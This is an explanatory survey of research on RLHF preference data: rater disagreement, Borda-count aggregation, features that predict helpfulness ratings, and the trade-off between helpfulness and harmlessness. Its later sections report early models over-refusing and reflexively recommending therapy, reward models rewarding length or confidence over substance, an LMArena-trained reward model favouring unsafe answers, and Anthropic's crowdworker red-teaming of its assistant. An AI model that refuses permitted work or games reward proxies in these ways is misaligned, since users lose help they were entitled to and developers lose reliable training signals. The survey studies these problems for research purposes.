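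Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, then ran a much larger survey. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses to each. One was a language model's default response, and the researchers had prepared the other three, usually so that two took opposite sides on a question of values and the third was balanced. They used two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus economic and physical security.

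In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position but spread widely, with a substantial share in each of the four combinations of values. So a developer who recruits raters from a single country still faces most of this disagreement. The survey can't show how often such differences matter in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the options to bring them out and their main analysis excludes cases where participants picked the default response.

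### One score for people who disagree

When raters want different things, a single reward model has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how the standard method does this. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. One example is who the rater is. Another, when a developer pools helpfulness and harmlessness data, is which of the two qualities the rater was judging.

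They prove that fitting scores with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a rater prefers the response to another one, averaged over all the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which each candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The result holds because, with the scores that minimize the loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

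One of their examples is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and have no interest in the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the raters are well-off and 20% are poor, and that they value three answers as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Answer covers | Value to well-off raters | Value to poor raters | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
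|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay writing | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 80% | 1 |
| Merit scholarships | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 50% | 0 |
| The Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% | −1 |

The Pell Grant answer has by far the highest average value but gets the lowest score. Changing the 20 to 2,000 would make no difference, because a comparison records only which answer a rater prefers, not how much is at stake. The strength of an objection is lost in the same way. If four raters find a joke slightly funnier than the alternative and a fifth finds it degrading, the joke wins 80% of its comparisons.

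The Borda count doesn't always favour the majority either. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but B gets the higher score. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and all of them against C, for an average of 70%. If C hadn't been an option, A would have won.

Raters who understood this could exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such incentives exist. Contractors have little reason to misreport, but people with a stake in how a chatbot treats a political question might do so.

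The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, so their scores only tend towards the Borda count. A prompt can also reveal context that would otherwise be hidden. If a student mentions that money is tight, the reward model can learn to score the Pell Grant answer highly for that prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, where a wide range can indicate disagreement. When they tested it on Anthropic's pooled data, its predictions revealed that the raters had been pursuing two different goals.

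### The choices on offer

Raters can only choose among the responses they see. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models their survey prompts and had GPT-4o judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models expressed secular values and favoured self-expression, and their range of values covered only 41% of the survey participants. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values.

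The lean matters for training because developers usually generate the responses for a comparison by sampling the same model several times. On average, only 15% of sets of four made this way contained even one response with traditional values. A religious rater who sees four secular replies to a bereaved user will pick one of them, and the reward model will learn something about tone or length rather than faith. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods failed to learn preferences along either contrast even from PRISM's responses, which came from 21 models.

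To address this, they asked one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" at once. The share of sets with a traditional option rose to 60%, and models learned the preferences better with every training method they tried. They used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of about 2,600 sets of responses, so disagreement is visible for those sets. In 44% of cases, the rater also explained the choice in writing.

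### The sociotechnical critique

In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) doubt that better data collection can solve the problem. They accept that feedback training has improved language models' performance, but they object to presenting it as a way to make AI safe or ethical. They call their critique sociotechnical because it considers a technology together with the people and institutions around it.

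They object that if a developer leaves crowdworkers to decide what "harmless" means, it can report progress towards a value that nobody has defined. They say this clashes with the responsibility that Askell and colleagues placed on whoever deploys an assistant. They also argue that raters can't speak for humanity. People in insecure paid work have reason to choose what they think a mostly American employer wants, so even raters recruited worldwide may reproduce the employer's own values. And they think a rater who sees a text in isolation can't judge many important harms, because these arise from how people and organisations use a system.

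These arguments vary in strength. The critics quote Anthropic's description accurately, but the company's worked examples show that its guidance was less vague than they suggest. The claim about employers is plausible, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a paid job and its instructions influenced their raters. But Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues support the claim with research on data workers in general, and they don't measure how much employers' influence distorts comparisons. In OpenAI's survey, 17 of the 19 contractors said the pay was fair, but OpenAI was both surveying and paying them. The point about harm in use is the hardest to answer, because raters, whoever they are, can't see what happens after a response is sent.

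The first two complaints are also in tension. If a developer defines "harmless" precisely, crowdworkers have less freedom and the developer's values count for more. Instead of leaving the decision to the developer, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues would have the people affected negotiate safety requirements for each setting, and would build smaller systems for limited purposes. This might work for a hospital's appointment assistant, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot whose users have little in common.

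The best reply to the critique would keep RLHF and change who takes part. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argued for this a year before the critique appeared, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* They draw on several writers in the philosophy of science who argued that people from different backgrounds notice what the others miss. In primatology, for example, researchers emphasised the role of males in shaping social hierarchies until more women entered the field and drew attention to what females did. More varied raters should likewise catch errors and one-sided answers that a uniform group would miss, which would make a model more accurate as well as fairer. An assistant will reflect somebody's values in any case, and a developer can widen its pool of raters without waiting for new institutions.

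The analogy is weakest where the ratings are combined. Scientists from different backgrounds correct each other by arguing, and one person with a good objection can change everyone's mind. Raters usually work alone. If one in five notices that an answer is biased, the other four outvote that person and the reward model learns to score the answer highly. A more diverse pool would therefore help most if developers also changed how they combine the ratings. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority when a text particularly affects that minority. Somebody would have to identify those texts and set the weights, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues would not want the developer to do this alone.

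## What makes raters call a response helpful?

Raters choosing the more helpful of two responses tend to pick the one that answers directly and makes concrete suggestions. Many also favour lists and headings over plain paragraphs. Their preferences about tone are less consistent, and a joke that wins votes on one website can lose them on another.

A comparison records which response a rater chose but not why, so researchers look for qualities that are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. They have usually picked one quality in advance, such as length or humour, and checked whether it predicted the choices, which works only for qualities someone has already thought of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds predictive qualities automatically and applies it to seven datasets.

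### Finding features without guessing them first

The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. Subtracting one response's list from the other's captures how the two differ, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers.

A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a limited set of components called features, using only a few at a time, makes the difference between two responses readable. Movva and colleagues allowed 32 features for each dataset and an average of four for each pair of responses. Because so few are available, a feature tends to capture one recurring kind of difference, such as whether one response uses emojis and the other doesn't.

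For each feature, a language model then reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and suggests a description, such as "uses emojis". A second model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. If these marks don't correlate with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 remain.

The last step relates each feature to the raters' choices. A logistic regression, which uses the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry formula, predicts the choice from the feature and the difference in word count. Including word count keeps a feature from seeming to matter just because the responses that have it are longer. The feature's effect is reported as a change in win rate, which is a response's chance of winning when it has more of the feature than the other response, minus its chance when it has less, at the same difference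 in length. If the responses are otherwise evenly matched, an effect of 20 percentage points means a response has a 60% chance of winning when it has more of the feature and a 40% chance when it has less.

The steps before the regression don't use the raters' choices. They show a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the differences between paired responses on which raters could show a preference. Expressed preferences are the features that predict what raters chose. If every answer to the career prompt is a bulleted list, the data can't show whether raters like bulleted lists. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instructions, but their measurable preferences differ. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and vary mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with a topic. Community Alignment's came from one model told to represent diverse values, and they vary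 more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

To see how much the named features explain, the researchers compared them with an ordinary reward model trained on the same choices. They measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Averaged over five datasets, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over chance. The figure was 93% for LMArena and 77% for PRISM, but only 30% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, so the features found there miss most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset. This may be because the autoencoder is given only the responses, while whether a response is helpful depends on the request. Embeddings that combined request and response improved prediction noticeably on HH-RLHF, but hardly at all on average.

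They also removed maths, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, so their results concern advice, opinion and conversation. The results don't show how much raters value a correct answer when there is one.

### Directness, detail and layout

The table shows, in percentage points, some of the effects that Movva and colleagues found. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors send a request to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The Reddit data consist of comments written by people, and the users who upvoted them serve as the raters.

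| Dataset | What the response does | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting: headings, lists, bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Gives concrete suggestions, without turning to ethical or social critique | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Uses narrative prose, not lists | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice in place of a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects in place of a direct answer | −14 |
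| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Directness and structured layout predicted raters' choices most consistently across datasets. Raters would probably prefer a response to the career prompt that listed five things to try over an essay on the meaning of work. The HH-RLHF results are harder to interpret. Crowdworkers who asked for advice and got "I'm not sure what you mean" had good reason to prefer the other response, and many of Anthropic's early models gave such answers when they could have helped. But a reward model trained on these choices may learn to give lower scores to all expressions of uncertainty, even justified ones, and to clarifying questions that would have helped later in the conversation.

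Raters care a great deal about layout, but they don't all prefer the same one. In Community Alignment, which makes it possible to follow individual raters, they disagreed more about paragraphs versus lists than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. A single reward model will still favor lists for this minority. When the researchers adjusted this one preference for each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, predictions of the person's other choices improved by up to 1.1 points of AUC.

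A different method gave similar results. For *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) showed 18,319 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena to GPT-4o, told it which response had won, and asked for likely reasons. It produced 4,469 distinct reasons, and 21 broad categories cover more than 89% of them. Clarity was a reason in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and concision in 15%. The reasons varied by subject, with humour and engagement mattering more for the arts and hardly at all for computer science.

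These reasons are GPT-4o's guesses, made with the result already known, and they may be plausible without being the real ones. Fifty people who looked at samples of the same pairs selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, but they were also guessing at other people's motives. Accuracy ranks high here partly because Vodrahalli and colleagues kept the technical questions.

Other preferences reverse between datasets. To compare them, Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. A flippant joke raised a response's predicted chance of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it, which was the strongest effect in that dataset. Reddit users favoured critical answers that stressed bad consequences, but Community Alignment's raters disfavoured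 such answers.

The setting explains some of the difference between Reddit users' and Anthropic crowdworkers' ratings. Reddit users are reading a public conversation among people, where one-liners are part of the fun, while Anthropic pays its crowdworkers to judge an assistant. Developers often pool such datasets, so the reward model has to fit one set of scores to groups with different ideas of a good answer.

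### Do raters reward politeness?

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found almost no relationship between politeness and raters' choices in HH-RLHF. Markers of politeness were about equally common in chosen and rejected responses, and the correlation between politeness and being chosen was about −0.007 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation for positive sentiment was also close to zero, at 0.017.

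Crowdworkers may still care about manners. Both responses in a pair came from language models that were usually courteous, so raters had little difference in politeness to choose between. HH-RLHF also mixes two kinds of comparison, and its entries include the earlier turns of the conversation, which are the same for both responses. Oprea and Bâra report an average length of about 950 characters, which suggests that their counts included these shared turns. If so, the counts would understate any difference between the final replies.

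Politeness also covers several behaviours, and Movva and colleagues got different results for them in the same dataset. A neutral tone without profanity raised the win rate by 14 points, and a closing question such as "Anything else?" raised it by 8. Failing to acknowledge a user's thanks lowered it by about 5, and apologies or pleasantries in place of an answer lowered it by about 3. Good wishes made no difference. Anthropic's crowdworkers seem to have disliked rudeness and appreciated some small courtesies, but not to have rewarded polite words in general.

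PRISM's raters preferred a neutral, formal tone, but the feature for this tone also includes avoiding inflammatory or partisan language. Participants were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and someone asking about abortion may want a calm and fair answer without caring whether it is formal. The regression can't separate calmness and fairness from formality because the autoencoder combined them into one feature. The raters also didn't want evasion, since responses that declined to express any view on a controversial topic lost 14 points.

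The evidence suggests that raters dislike offensive language and favor restraint on divisive subjects, but politeness is a poor summary of what they reward. Their preference for formality disappears on Reddit, where slang helps a response's ratings.

### Length

Early RLHF models often wrote longer answers after training, which most researchers treated as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues asked how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT's human comparisons of answers to general questions, technical answers ranked by upvotes, and dialogues with automatically generated labels.

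On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. These rises accounted for only 2% of the total gain, so nearly all of the improvement came from longer answers. Rises within bands accounted for 27% of the gain for the dialogues and 53% for the technical answers, which had less room to grow because they started near the length limit.

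Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded an answer only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the dialogues, it won 64% of the time, compared with 63%. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% and 52% of the time on these two datasets, so training for length must have changed other features of the answers too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing more. Language models judged the comparisons, and they may be biased towards long answers.

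Raters' preferences account for only part of the reward model's bias toward length. In the WebGPT data, longer answers won only slightly more often than shorter ones, but the reward model exaggerated this preference, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the data by length, the correlation vanished, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because it had relied mostly on length.

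These were small models trained on public data, and researchers have since corrected for length in both training and analysis. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 method that changes the training loss so that preference training lengthens responses less. Movva and colleagues hold length fixed when they measure the effect of Markdown on LMArena. The size of the preference for longer responses also varies. In HH-RLHF, according to Oprea and Bâra, chosen responses are only about three words longer than rejected ones.

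A longer answer is often better because it contains more information. But a reward model may learn to score length itself, and so give higher scores to answers padded with words that add nothing.

### Confidence

Raters also tend to score a response higher when it sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each answer, and another rated its assertiveness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68.

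Hosking and colleagues leave open whether assertiveness raises quality ratings, since people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. The hidden instructions don't resolve this, because the cautious instruction, which produced the lowest-rated answers, also raised the rate of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Refusing a reasonable request lowered quality ratings more than any other error the researchers studied.

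The evidence that tone affects whether raters notice errors is stronger, because the researchers left refusals out of that analysis and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer. A reward model trained on such judgements would score confident mistakes too high and careful, correct answers too low.

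The evidence that RLHF passes this bias on to models is weaker. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality ratings. But the models differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not have been the cause.

Raters don't always prefer confidence. Movva and colleagues found that responses giving a definitive answer gained 8 points on Reddit, where many posts ask for advice, but responses asserting definitive opinions lost 8 points in PRISM. People seem to want confident answers to practical questions and more tentative answers to questions about values.

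### Which difference decided the choice?

All these estimates are difficult because two responses usually differ in many ways at once, and the rater chooses between whole responses. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, not that the student preferred names near the start of the alphabet, though the choice fits either explanation equally well. A standard preference model lacks this common sense and treats every difference it can represent as a possible reason for the choice.

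When two features always appear together in the preferred response, the ratings can't show how much each one contributes to the reward. Suppose a response's score is *a* points if it is specific plus *b* points if it uses bullets. In every comparison, one answer is specific and bulleted and the other is vague and in plain prose, and raters choose the first 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then requires a gap of 1 point, so *a* + *b* = 1. The data fit equally well if raters care only about being specific (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) or only about bullets (*a* = 0, *b* = 1).

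If both values start at zero, training raises them equally, to 0.5 each. A vague bulleted list then scores half a point more than the same text in prose, although no rater has compared the two. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bulleted version over the prose one by about 150.

The developer needs pairs in which the two features vary independently, such as the same vague advice with and without bullets. If raters split evenly on those, b must be zero. More comparisons like the earlier ones won't help. Large datasets contain some of this independent variation, and regression uses it to separate the effects of the features it includes, but it can't correct for qualities that nobody has measured. If well-formatted answers on LMArena also tend to come from more capable models, some of the 19 points for Markdown may be due to better content.

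Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the effects they report may not be causal, but add that a model can learn a feature whether or not that feature caused the rater's choice. Their figures are therefore a better guide to what training might reinforce than to what raters want.

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, probably because raters found the emphasis irrelevant. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and a response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. The model had been told to express diverse values, and it inserted them where they didn't belong. General hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters described their politics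 as centre or left. Even so, a reward model could learn from these ratings to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

Asking raters for their reasons only partly explains their choices. Some of Community Alignment's raters explained their choices in writing, and 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33% for four features picked at random. But people find it hard to judge one quality separately from the rest. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, they rightly called it irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

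Another approach is to have a language model propose the reasons and then test them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) search for a short list of written principles, such as "select the more polite output", that lets a language model reproduce the raters' choices. They point out that such a list loses information and that other lists might reproduce the choices equally well. Movva and colleagues compared ten of their own features with ten of these principles on each of five datasets, and found that 43 of the 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also missed LMArena raters' preference for Markdown.

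Wojtowicz and colleagues try to give the preference model some of the common sense it lacks. A language model lists reasons people might have for choosing between options and condenses them into about ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and intensity of action for films. The preference model can then use only these dimensions to explain choices. After each choice, some versions also show people what the program has inferred and let them correct it.

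In experiments with about 450 people each, limiting the model to named dimensions improved its predictions by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 points for films, compared with the same number of random dimensions. Random dimensions are an easy baseline to beat, and a standard statistical method that finds the main directions of variation without naming them did as well as the named dimensions on films. Letting people remove wrong inferences added 4.5 points for the dilemmas but nothing for films, even though people preferred the resulting descriptions of their taste.

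Neither experiment used chatbot responses, which seem to be a harder case. Fifteen named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among responses, while the dimensions for dilemmas, films and wines captured about 15% or more.

Bhalla and colleagues ask which differences between responses a developer wants the model to learn, rather than what motivates the raters. Before training begins, they list the concepts that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. The developer can then keep the model from learning an unwanted concept, for example by reducing the reward in proportion to how strongly a response expresses it. The developer can also add an instruction during training that asks for responses expressing the unwanted concept, and remove it afterwards. The model can then learn to associate the concept with the instruction.

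To test methods for removing unwanted traits, researchers planted traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence in 5% of a model's training data. Most of the methods greatly reduced the planted trait, although deleting individual tokens was less reliable for traits that affect a whole response. Planted traits are an easy case, however, because everyone agrees that they should be removed. Headings can be useful, so a developer who subtracts the score for them gives the model less reason to organise good answers as well as less reason to decorate bad ones.

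The same information can be built into the reward model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compute the score as a weighted sum of features that a language model has described. A developer can then see which features raised a score and change their weights, though someone still has to decide which features should count.

### What helps and what only looks helpful

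One way to test whether a feature makes a response more helpful is to ask whether the user would be better off with more of it and everything else unchanged. Concrete suggestions clearly help when someone has asked for ideas. Lists help readers who like to scan, but not those who prefer paragraphs. Extra length helps only when it carries information the user needs, and a confident tone helps only when the confidence is justified. Raters' choices can't settle whether a feature helps, because they show which response people picked, not how useful it turned out to be.

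In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared the plans people expected to help them with the plans that actually helped. They gave 126 people a total of 300 maths and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by a language model. Participants chose the plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random, and the researchers recorded how quickly and accurately they answered.

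The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions. Six reward models did little better, picking the more helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time. Individual differences don't explain the result, since people did about equally well with the plan they chose and the one they rejected.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The researchers had checked the plans by hand, so the choice was often between two decent ones. Each plan also had only about seven users, so the study must sometimes have misidentified the better plan, which pulls every predictor's accuracy towards 50%. But the measurements did contain some signal, because when GPT-4o carried out the trivia plans itself, the plan that worked better for it was also better for people 63% of the time.

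Some features that people preferred also helped them. In trivia, participants preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step, and those plans worked better. They also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, but these did not clearly work better. In maths, they preferred repetitive wording, which probably made a plan look orderly but made no detectable difference to their results.

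For one question in a study by Balepur and colleagues, people compared two correct plans for working out how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game. Most preferred the plan that used her points for the whole season, perhaps because adding everything up before dividing is familiar advice. Only 30% of those who used that plan got the answer right first time, compared with everyone who used the other plan, which worked out her points per game first. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts by people and by GPT-4o and found that most involved a correct step carried out badly, which is hard to foresee when comparing two plans.

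## What makes a response count as harmless, and how is that weighed against helpfulness?

A helpful response has to contain something the user can use, but a harmless one can contain almost nothing, because nobody can misuse the sentence "I can't answer that". Refusing is therefore an easy way for a model to earn reward for harmlessness but not for helpfulness, and developers have spent years looking for ways to reward it less.

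### Anthropic's red-teaming task

Bai and colleagues collected their harmlessness data by having crowdworkers attack the assistant, a practice called red-teaming. A crowdworker might ask for help planning a bank robbery or try to provoke the assistant into abusive language. At every turn the assistant gave two responses, the crowdworker chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that response. Because the content could be upsetting, the researchers often invited people to switch to the helpfulness task.

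The researchers trained the reward model to give a higher score to the response that the crowdworker had not picked. Suppose both responses to the would-be bank robber contain a plan, one detailed and one vague. The crowdworker picks the detailed plan, so training raises the score of the vague one. The reward model learns that a vague plan is less bad than a detailed one, but it gets no example of a good answer.

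Crowdworkers were asked to choose the worse response partly because this let them find out how badly the assistant could behave, which was useful for a separate project on red-teaming. The researchers had also tried asking people to provoke harm but choose the less harmful response, and some crowdworkers found this confusing and made mistakes.

The drawback was that every choice in red-teaming steered the conversation towards worse behaviour, unlike in the helpfulness task, where every choice steered it towards better. From the second turn on, the assistant in a red-teaming conversation had already given the worse of two answers. As a result, the data contained many examples of what to avoid but hardly any of how to deal well with someone who wants to do harm.

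### How early models became too cautious

At an earlier stage of the project, many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Someone who had lost enthusiasm for a career might well have got this advice instead of five ideas for regaining it. Researchers use the term over-refusal for declining a request that is safe to answer, and automatically recommending therapy is a milder form of the same fault.

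Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. They compared the policy's scores with those of the responses in the comparison data. On red-teaming prompts, the policy scored near the top of the range, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On helpfulness prompts, it scored in the ordinary range and still had plenty of room to improve.

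They thought the imbalance arose because refusing is easier to learn than helping. To score well on a red-teaming prompt, a model only has to recognise that the request is harmful and decline. Another of their experiments suggests that harmful requests are easy to recognise. They used the internal activity of their largest model to build a detector that measured how far a request differed from ordinary ones. After seeing ten harmful examples, it scored a harmful request higher than an ordinary one about 94% of the time.

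More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because if a flat refusal is the least harmful response possible, no other response can beat it in a comparison. The researchers wanted an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". To train one, they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead of the worst, and they recommended that other developers do the same. In the meantime, they partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning stage.

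The resulting models were very helpful and much harder to provoke than models trained for helpfulness alone. The final model was still sometimes evasive. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it had no opinions on subjective matters like beauty, but it gave a full answer when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy. The researchers could control the model's level of caution by changing the balance between the two aims. With the same crowdworker choices, they could produce a model that avoided nearly every sensitive subject or one that almost always engaged.

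### When raters vote against refusals

Whether raters prefer refusals varies between datasets. Movva and colleagues searched preference datasets for features that predict raters' choices. In the LMArena votes, the largest effect they found was from refusing the user's request, which lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points.

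The LMArena result seems to reflect more than annoyance at over-refusal. When the researchers read the pairs in which the feature was strongest, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often set against a response that supplied the unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Responses that avoided sexual descriptions or role-play also lost 14 points, and this effect did not change when the researchers excluded every pair with an explicit refusal.

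The two groups of raters don't necessarily have opposite values, because they were given different tasks. Someone who asks for an abusive joke on LMArena has a reason to vote for the response that tells it. Anthropic's red-teamers also asked for abuse, but their task was to say which response was more harmful. The same person could easily vote for the joke on LMArena and mark it as the more harmful response when rating for Anthropic.

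The difference strongly affects what a reward model learns. Movva and colleagues trained one on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model must pick the best of several responses. Picking at random would give 25% accuracy, but this model scored 8.9%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. The researchers then took the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in areas such as maths and following instructions.

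At 46% accuracy, the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The swap also replaces the voters' judgement with the researchers' own. That is easy to defend when the request was for something illegal, but a developer who corrects votes this way can no longer say that human preferences alone set the objective.

Besides training, the votes affect LMArena's rankings, which developers use to show how good their models are. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some models had evidently ranked lower in the original because they refused requests.

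### Mixing the data

The simplest way to combine the two aims is to put all the comparisons together and train one reward model on them. The developer controls the balance through the share of each kind of data, or by giving one kind more weight in the loss:

loss = helpfulness loss + w × harmlessness loss

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance (50%) on the other, so they had learned a rule that was wrong there. The response that complies with the request is usually labeled better in the helpfulness data and worse in the harmlessness data.

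Large models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both and were less sensitive to the proportions than small models were. When the researchers raised w from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that a reward model first classifies a request as reasonable or harmful and then scores the responses accordingly, and that larger models are better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

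Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found less encouraging results for mixed training in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, starting from six language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Each language model was trained separately on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data and on both, with three runs of each. Of the benchmark items that at least one of the two specialised models scored correctly, the mixed model also scored 57% correctly on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

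Mixed training preserved simple behaviour best. The mixed models kept 96% of the correct answers on one standard test of instruction-following and 87% on a test of refusing offensive requests. They kept only about a quarter of them on several tests designed to catch answers that look helpful but miss the point of the instruction.

These percentages make mixed training look worse than it is, as results on the XSTest benchmark show. XSTest contains unsafe requests that a model should refuse and safe requests that merely sound dangerous. The last column below is the simple average of the accuracies on the two kinds of request.

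| Training data | Accuracy where refusing is right | Accuracy where answering is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75% |

The harmlessness model favoured refusal almost regardless of the request, while the helpfulness model nearly always favoured an answer. Their mistakes were opposite, so at least one of them was right on almost every item. The mixed model was not right that often, but it was the only one of the three that distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones at all well.

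Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for a cause inside the networks. For each specialised model, they picked out the 10% of its neurons with the highest average activity on its own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half of these neurons, compared with 30% for random sets spread over the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered accuracy by little more than a point at most.

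Shared neurons could help with both aims, since each requires a model to understand the request. To test this, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialised model into the mixed one. They recorded whether the two copies changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction (a score of 1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, which supports their conclusion that the two aims compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the average was only −0.04, so the evidence for a conflict there is weak.

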